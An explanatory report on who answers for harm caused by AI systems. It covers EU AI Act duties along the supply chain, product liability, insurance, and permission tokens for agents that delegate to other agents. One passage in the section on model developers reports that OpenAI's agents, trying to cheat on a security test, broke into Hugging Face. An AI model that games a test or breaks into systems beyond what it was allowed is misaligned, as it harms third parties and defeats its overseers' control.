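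The third situation may apply to people who do not think of themselves as building anything. A company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk, and the text expressly includes general-purpose systems. An office manager who sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank 300 applicants may, probably without knowing it, have made the employer a provider, which must run a risk management system and sign a declaration of conformity.

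Once a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, listed these items and added fines for companies that withhold them.

However, the original company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a chatbot maker whose customer ignores the terms. But a company can easily add one sentence to its terms of use, and this leaves such a customer with all of a provider's duties but no right to the information needed to perform them.

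The case for Article 25 is that a company should answer for changes nobody else could have tested. If the supermarket retrains the tool on records from a time when it promoted few women, the Canadian company cannot have checked the result. The rule's weakness is that it transfers the provider's whole role at once. Most of the retrained tool's behaviour may still come from the original design. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, both companies could be decisive for a wrongful rejection, yet only one counts as the provider under the Act.

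The RTR, an Austrian regulator, lists six roles under the AI Act: provider, product manufacturer, authorised representative, importer, distributor and deployer. Applicants are "affected persons", a separate category. The European Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

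### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for deployers such as the supermarket, though a consultant writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many deployers treat the EU AI Act as "the vendor's job". The supermarket must use the tool as instructed and give the people who oversee it training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities.

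Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to help decide about applicants must tell them so. If it uses such a system on its own staff, it must first inform them and their representatives. Member states may give workers more protection than the Act does (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The rule on records looks weak for hiring. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over applications from 2017 onwards. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have had none for most of those years. A rejected applicant may also need more than six months to suspect a pattern.

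Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. They must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the authority of the results. A city council that buys the hiring tool must therefore do the assessment, but the supermarket need not, even if it rejects fifty times as many people. The supermarket will probably still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of that document in the Article 27 assessment, but parts copied from a privacy review may contain little about discrimination.

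The Omnibus also made it easier for employers to look for bias, though the Act does not require them to. Since July 2026, deployers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions forbid passing the data to anyone else, so the supermarket could not use this permission to send applicants' ethnicity to the Canadian company, which is the party able to combine results from many small employers. Each company can test its own part of the process, but the rule makes it harder for them to test the whole process together.

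### Reporting a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

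These deadlines suit a machine that injures somebody on a known day. A hiring tool is more likely to breach fundamental rights by discriminating, which nobody can see in a single rejection. Suppose the supermarket's analyst notices in March that the tool has passed 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women since Christmas. This may be a serious incident, or just a reason to look further. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the law for being vague about when an incident counts as serious.

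The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the reporting duty. An employer that waits for a lawyer to confirm unlawful discrimination before telling the provider would defeat that aim. The Commission should have issued final guidance by August 2025 but had not done so by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

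After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule is sensible, but it binds the provider and not its suppliers. If the American company replaces its general model the following week, the version that ranked the applicants may be gone. The provider can use its written agreement with the model maker to require that old versions be kept.

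Where the report goes depends on whether the same company built both the system and its underlying model. The Canadian company would report to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. If the American company had built the hiring tool on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents involving those models, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains.

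### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament, the bodies writing the technical standards had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law has fixed dates, so the rules will start whether or not the standards exist.

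Some articles have kept their start dates but have no practical effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, and the Omnibus did not move the right to an explanation in Article 86 either. But both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines a high-risk system is among those postponed. The Commission's slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) conclude that Article 86 has no practical effect until somebody is subject to it. The same reasoning applies to incident reports. A rejected applicant in Madrid who invokes Article 86 today will get nothing from it and should rely on the GDPR.

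A less noticed provision, which could matter for much longer, exempts systems already on the market before the start date from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider needs to have sold only one copy. If the Canadian company lawfully sells its hiring tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, and private employers that use it are exempt from the deployer duties too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also rewards them for rushing a product out and then leaving it unchanged. Whether an update to the underlying general model counts as a significant design change will probably be disputed.

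Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. That seems right about the core duties, which are nearly all intact, but it understates the changes to Article 25. A supplier that could once refuse to cooperate at little risk now faces a fine. Authorities still have to impose that fine, however, and in summer 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act.

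### Illinois and South Korea

Illinois puts the duty on the employer. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group. Employers must also tell people that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment does not list any documents that a model maker or vendor must hand over.

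An Illinois applicant can therefore complain about the employer without working out which of five companies caused the rejection. But the employer is responsible for a tool it may be unable to inspect. A large retailer may be able to negotiate for information when it buys the tool, while a restaurant with thirty staff will not.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products or services built on it, and it counts hiring among the "high-impact" uses. Those companies must manage risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain results as far as is technically possible. An employer that only uses a bought tool to pick its own staff is probably a "user" under the Act, with none of these duties. The same supermarket would be the main responsible party in Illinois, one of several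 in the EU, and hardly responsible at all under the Korean Act. The highest fine in Korea is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Dividing duties helps when each company does its part, but when something goes wrong, it can give every company a reason to blame another. Financial regulators have long used an alternative, holding one firm responsible for everything that passes through it.

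On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained the failure in a 2013 order. Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg that nobody had used since 2003. It split a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

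In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. No written procedure required a second person to check the work. When trading opened, the signal switched Power Peg on in the eighth server. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

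Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC could hold the broker responsible without deciding whether to blame the technician, the programmers of 2005, the person who reused the signal, or whoever ignored the emails. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker that can send orders to an exchange to have controls that block orders above set financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. Those controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no check in between. Now a broker may buy its checking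 software from someone else, but the customer cannot set or switch off the limits. A broker can, by written contract, assign certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. One of its failings was having no automatic control to enforce the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up.

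The market access rule had been in force for about a year and did not prevent the disaster, but it had settled in advance who would be responsible. It put the duty on the firm that could have checked orders just before they reached the exchange. Knight also bore the trading loss, which gave it a far stronger reason to be careful than any fine. An employer has less reason to be careful because its hiring tool's mistakes harm the applicants, so a hiring version of the rule would need larger penalties to have the same effect.

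The supermarket could still borrow the idea of a last check by holding back each day's rejections until its own program, which the vendor cannot alter, has compared pass rates with the usual range. Nobody would need to understand the general model to do this. The check would be better at catching a sudden fault like Knight's than a steady bias present in the figures from the start.

### Naming a senior manager

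Holding a firm responsible does not settle who inside it is responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided personal responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. The UK then introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

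A regulator can penalise a senior manager only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but reversed this before it took effect.

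The case of TSB, a British bank, is the closest the regime has come to a test on a technical handoff. In April 2018 TSB moved the accounts of about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their money or saw other people's details. A sister company, SABIS, built and ran the system, using dozens of other suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had accepted SABIS's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB properly checked them.

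Abarca was responsible for supervising the company that wrote the faulty software and ran the data centres, and he had the seniority to demand evidence and to advise against going ahead. He was therefore penalised for something within his control. His penalty was small compared with the £48.65 million that regulators fined the bank.

In Britain, the senior manager for a business area is responsible for any use of AI in that area, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained in 2024. Regulators have not created a separate senior post for AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should obtain before they rely on AI. The same month, the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, which considered how accountability should work as AI systems act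 with less human direction. Although it is already clear in law who is responsible, managers lack a clear idea of what counts as "reasonable steps" for a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict and whose supplier may change it without asking them.

### Does every AI agent need an owner?

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advise naming a human for each AI decision, but one objection is that the named person may have no control. The British regime partly answers this objection by naming people near the top, who have budgets and can refuse to launch a product. It also judges them by the steps they took, not by the outcome, so a manager who tested a supplier's claims and was deceived has a defence. An "owner" whom a company picks from middle management may have neither that authority nor that defence. If the company divides 600 AI agents among 20 managers, each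 owns 30, and reviewing each agent for an hour a month takes up most of a working week.

Signing a certification can also become a formality. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the broker's controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight's 2012 certification fell short because it stated that Knight had processes for complying, but not that its controls complied.

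A company can test an ownership scheme before anything goes wrong by checking what the owner can do day to day. The owner of the supermarket's hiring tool should be able to suspend it without asking permission, refuse an update, see the pass rates for each group and pay for an outside test. If the sales director can overrule a suspension, the sales director is the real owner and the company should record them as the owner.

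Even a powerful owner depends on suppliers. The supermarket's head of recruitment cannot take reasonable steps against a flaw that only the model maker knows about. Article 25 makes suppliers share information with the provider, but the Act entitles a deployer such as the supermarket only to the provider's instructions for use. The supermarket should therefore ask in the contract for the suppliers' information, in a form that a recruiter can use.

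## Who pays when a chain of people and machines causes harm?

A fine under the AI Act goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the person harmed by an AI system. That person usually has to bring a claim against somebody, and will get money only if the defendant has both a legal duty to pay and the means to do so.

Suppose the hospital delivery robot that cuts through a waiting area breaks a visitor's hip, leading to €100,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. A developer wrote the navigation software, an integrator built it into the robot and sold the robot under its own name, and the hospital is the deployer.

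### Four routes to compensation

| Route | What the visitor must prove | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the visitor a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Hospital, integrator or developer |
| Product liability | The robot was defective and the defect caused the injury | Integrator or developer |
| Liability for those who act on one's behalf | Somebody wronged the visitor while doing the defendant's work | That person's employer, here probably the hospital |
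| Strict liability | The thing or activity caused the injury | Whoever keeps or runs it |

The visitor can sue anyone for negligence, but has to show what a careful hospital or developer would have done differently. That is hard when the technology is new and has few settled standards. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, warns companies that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once their industry has agreed on standards.

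The third route normally needs a human wrongdoer. If a porter ignored a warning and sent the robot through the waiting area, the hospital pays for the porter's carelessness even if its managers did everything right. If no person did anything wrong, it is unclear whether this route applies, because a robot cannot commit a legal wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised what it did. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court treated the software vendor, rather than the software, as the employers' agent.

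Strict liability is the easiest route for a victim, but lawmakers reserve it for particular dangers. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally pays when its operation injures somebody, even if the car had no defect and everyone was careful. Few countries have such a rule for hospital robots. Product liability falls between strict and fault-based liability, since the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness.

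### Two chatbots and a Californian statute

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page on the same website with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

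Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the claim in 2024 called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a straightforward application of negligence law.

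New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised people on running a business, gave bad advice that nobody at City Hall had written. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that it told owners they could take a cut of workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment.

A restaurant owner who followed the advice on tips would still owe the workers their money, and might want to recover it from the city. This would be harder than Moffatt's claim against the airline, and the city might pay nothing for the same kind of mistake. New York courts generally require someone who sues a city over careless official advice to show that the city owed them a special duty, beyond its duty to the public. The owner would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a chatbot without checking the law.

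California has since addressed Air Canada's argument in AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not itself make anyone liable. A defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore still come up in a Californian court in a weaker form, with a developer arguing that no careful developer would have expected the machine's decision.

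### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces 1985 rules written with physical goods in mind. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, states that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A later correction changed the date to 8 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules.

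Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Information does not, and neither does free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But if the integrator builds such software into its robot, the integrator is liable for the software's defects.

#### Which losses count

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Only human beings can claim. It does not cover pure financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination, so claims over Robodebt's false debts, Mobley's rejections and Moffatt's air fare would have to rely on other laws.

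This exclusion matters for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries a defect causes, but not for money the agent loses. The American bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

#### How the visitor would prove the claim

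A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The integrator therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot learned its short cut after delivery.

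The visitor still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but gets considerable help. A plausible claim, supported perhaps by witnesses and a doctor's report, is enough for the court to order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the integrator to present that evidence in a form outsiders can understand. The court must presume that the robot was defective if:

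- the integrator fails to disclose the evidence;
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, for example by lacking a log that the law requires;
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Once the visitor has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

Disclosure may produce thousands of pages of test records that no injured visitor could interpret. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The visitor does not have to explain how the AI works to qualify. The integrator can rebut any of these presumptions. Judges will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only court decisions will settle when a software fault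 justifies compensation.

One defence could reopen the responsibility gap. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The integrator might argue that nobody could have discovered this short cut. That looks weak, because a test with a few people sitting in a waiting area could have shown that the robot would drive through them. The law firm Covington's tracker (2025), which runs to August 2026, lists nine countries that have opted to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft does not include it.

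#### Who is liable

The visitor can claim from the integrator as manufacturer, and from the developer if its software made the robot defective. If either is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, the visitor can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe the visitor.

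The hospital is not on this list, though it would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot, perhaps by retraining it, and then put it into service. Otherwise the visitor can claim against the hospital only under national law, usually by proving negligence. The directive therefore works best against companies that make AI products and does little about organisations that use them badly.

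#### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas confirms that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December.

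Victims generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has adopted it. If the robot breaks a visitor's hip in Madrid before Spain adopts the directive, the visitor will have to sue under the old Spanish law, which the court must interpret in line with the directive as far as it can.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to leave little room for this. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain in those countries. Denmark proposes requiring distributors to prove they were not at fault.

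### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers, for any kind of loss that national law compensates.

The proposal had two main tools. First, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If they refused, the court could have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. Second, a claimant who had established certain kinds of fault could have asked the court to presume that the fault influenced the AI's output, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

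If the Spanish supermarket whose hiring tool rejected an applicant had ignored the instructions for use, a court could have presumed that this affected the ranking. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but an applicant who has never seen the tool's scores may be unable to do so. The order to disclose would probably have helped the applicant more than the presumption, though neither would have made a careful company liable.

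### When one of the companies cannot pay

Suppose a court finds the developer 50 percent responsible for the visitor's injury, the integrator 30 percent and the hospital 20 percent, and the integrator is insolvent. If liability is separate, each party owes only its own share. Under joint liability, each owes the visitor the full amount, although the visitor can collect it only once. Whoever pays can seek contributions from the others.

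| Rule | Developer pays | Integrator pays | Hospital pays | Visitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is solvent | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Separate shares | €50,000 | €0 | €20,000 | €70,000 |
| Joint liability, gap split in proportion to fault | €71,429 | €0 | €28,571 | €100,000 |
| Joint liability, hospital pays first and recovers only the developer's own share | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 | €100,000 |

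Joint liability moves the €30,000 gap from the visitor to the solvent parties. The hospital chose the integrator and could have checked its finances or insisted on insurance, whereas the visitor had no say. But the rule can be harsh. If the developer were also insolvent, the hospital would pay €100,000 despite bearing only a fifth of the fault. Some American states therefore apply joint liability only to parties whose share of the fault is above a certain level. Florida mostly makes each party pay only its own share, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation in *Benavides*.

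The Product Liability Directive makes the developer and the integrator jointly liable. National law determines whether the hospital is also liable with them. An integrator can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company. Here the agreement would not help the developer, because the visitor can claim the full amount from it directly and an insolvent integrator cannot contribute. Member states may, but need not, set up a scheme to compensate victims when nobody can pay, preferably without public money.

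### Making the cheapest preventer pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose each robot has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a €100,000 injury, so the expected cost is €1,000 a year. The developer could prevent nearly all of these injuries with a software change that costs €50 per robot per year. The integrator could fit a better sensor for €300, or the hospital could pay an attendant €20,000 to walk beside the robot. If the developer must pay for injuries, it will make the software change, because the change costs far less than the injuries it prevents.

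If the hospital had to pay instead, it would save money by paying the developer to change the software. In theory, then, the developer would make the same fix whoever is liable. But the hospital may not know the fix exists, and one customer among hundreds can rarely get a supplier to change its product.

Contracts can undo the incentive. If the developer's terms oblige the hospital to reimburse any damages, the visitor still gets the money, but the developer saves €50 and the hospital carries a €1,000 risk that it cannot cheaply reduce. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the AI in practice. The EU directive forbids companies from limiting their liability towards the injured person, but leaves them largely free to shift the cost among themselves afterwards.

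Hidden evidence has a similar effect. If only one victim in 25 can prove the claim, the developer's expected payment falls from €1,000 to €40 per robot, which is less than the fix costs. A developer that considers only money will then skip the fix. Disclosure rules therefore affect how safe products are as well as who gets compensated.

The argument also holds only if a court can tell who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. With an AI system, the answer may depend on test results that only the developer has. Sometimes two parties both have to act to prevent the harm. For example, the €50 change is useless if the hospital switches it off to speed up deliveries.

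### Dogs, foxes and wolves

According to Farrar, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them. They borrow their categories from medieval English law on animals.

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian", such as the MyCity chatbot: the owner fixes mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of developers have altered: mostly tolerated |
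| High risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | "Wolf", such as a future network of AI agents that earn money and create more agents |

The scheme's best feature is that it addresses ownership before anything goes wrong. A regulator who finds a dangerous system with no owner can act immediately, as medieval villagers did with wolves, without waiting for a victim to look for someone to sue. The maker of a "fox" would still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

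Real systems would be harder to sort because the same general-purpose model can suggest recipes in one product and prioritise emergency patients in another. The label therefore has to attach to the use, which can change quickly. New York law may also deny a misled restaurant owner a claim, and calling MyCity a Pomeranian does not change that. The categories could even reward a company for giving up control of a system, since an owner pays and a former owner may not. The law would need to hold whoever released a wolf responsible for it, even after they have lost control.

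### Should model developers pay?

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. The case for closing them follows from Calabresi's argument, since a developer can see failures across all its customers and correct them once, while a hospital or a restaurant cannot inspect the model.

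Pressure to act grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU's new directive would probably not help in such a case, because it compensates people, not companies, and a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

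*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over this question in October 2026. Socialists called for the return of the withdrawn directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development, and compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer everyone expects to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

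Kokalari's reply does not fully answer the point, because the AI Act can lead to a fine but does not compensate anyone. A better objection is that a developer cannot foresee or control what every customer does. If the developer always paid, a hospital would have less reason to keep its robot out of the waiting area, and the developer might stop selling to hospitals. Strict liability could also drive out small companies and people who publish open models, leaving only firms rich enough to pay. These objections count against making developers pay for everything, but they are weaker against making them pay for faults that were in the model before any customer received it, or for harm during tests, when no customer shares the blame.

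### What insurers will cover

Liability helps a victim only if the defendant can pay, and for many companies that depends on insurance. Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An integrator that renews its usual policy without reading it could lose cover for its robots. Reed Smith advises companies to check their exclusions against the new directive, including its provisions on lost data and psychological injury.

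Other insurers sell policies made for AI. Munich Re covers systems that perform worse than their makers promised, and Armilla offers liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Before it insures AI agents, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has them audited against a standard it developed. An insurer that charges less for a well-tested robot gives the integrator a reason to test, but past claims are still too few for anyone to know the right price.

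Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a €100,000 injury. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or €10 million. If every robot runs the same software and the only danger is a flaw that affects them all at once, each year brings a 1 percent chance of 10,000 claims, or €1 billion, and otherwise none. The average cost is still €10 million a year, but in the second case the insurer could collect premiums for decades and then be unable to pay. A government that made insurance compulsory for such robots, as most do for cars, would have to decide who pays if the €1 billion in claims arrives.

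## What changes when AI agents delegate to other agents?

Companies now sell AI agents that search, book and pay through a customer's own accounts. These agents can pass parts of the work to programs run by other companies. If an agent wastes a customer's money, the customer may not know which program spent it, whereas a hospital visitor injured by a robot can at least read the maker's name on the machine.

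Suppose Nora asks her assistant, an AI agent, to book a trip to Lisbon from 12 to 15 March for under €800. The assistant hires a travel agent, which is also a program, to find flights and a hotel. The travel agent calls a third company's payment agent, which pays for them. Nora then discovers she has a non-refundable room for the following weekend. She will want to know who allowed the payment, who got the dates wrong and who will refund her.

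### How an access token loses the trail

When an app asks to see someone's calendar and the person clicks "Allow", the calendar service gives the app an access token, a string of characters the app presents when it wants to read the calendar. Many AI agents use the same system to reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to an article published by O'Reilly, the system was designed for one person who clicks and one program that receives the token.

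An assistant that passes on work therefore has two poor choices. It can hand over its own token, which lets the travel agent do everything Nora allowed the assistant to do, perhaps including reading her email. The log then shows the assistant's token, although the travel agent made the request. Or the assistant can hand over nothing, in which case the travel agent books through its own account and no record connects the booking to Nora. If several agents share one company account, all their actions look alike.

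Access can also widen without anyone deciding it should. In one of O'Reilly's examples, an assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent then has records that no policy entitled it to see, which the article calls a "ghost permission". Its writer is developing one of the proposed replacements for ordinary tokens and so has a stake in the problem, but the problem follows from how the tokens work.

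A 2020 internet standard for exchanging tokens partly addresses this. It has an optional field that names the program now acting and the programs that acted before it. The earlier names can help an investigator afterwards, but services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

### Permissions that shrink at each step

In February 2026 three researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a fuller scheme. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, would require an agent that passes on part of a task to pass on only the authority which that part needs. Nora's trip might then look like this:

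| From | To | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Assistant | Plan and book a trip to Lisbon, 12–15 March | €800 |
| Assistant | Travel agent | Choose flights and a hotel for those dates | €760 |
| Travel agent | Payment agent | Pay one named airline | €310 |
| Travel agent | Payment agent | Pay one named hotel | €420 |

The travel agent never sees Nora's email, and someone who hijacked the payment agent could pay only that airline and that hotel. For risky tasks, each permission would last only as long as the task. If an agent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain.

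Tomašev and colleagues suggest building this on macaroons, a type of token that researchers described in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction to it, but nobody can remove one. The service that issues the token starts from a secret key k and computes a signature from the token's identifier:

s₀ = H(k, identifier).

Each new restriction c produces a new signature from the previous one:

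sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each agent passes on the full list of restrictions but only the latest signature. The payment agent can't delete a restriction that the travel agent added, because it would need the signature from before that step and can't work it out. The service has k, so it can recompute the signatures from the beginning and reject any token with an altered list.

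A limit built into a token is also safer than one written in a message, which can weaken as agents relay it.

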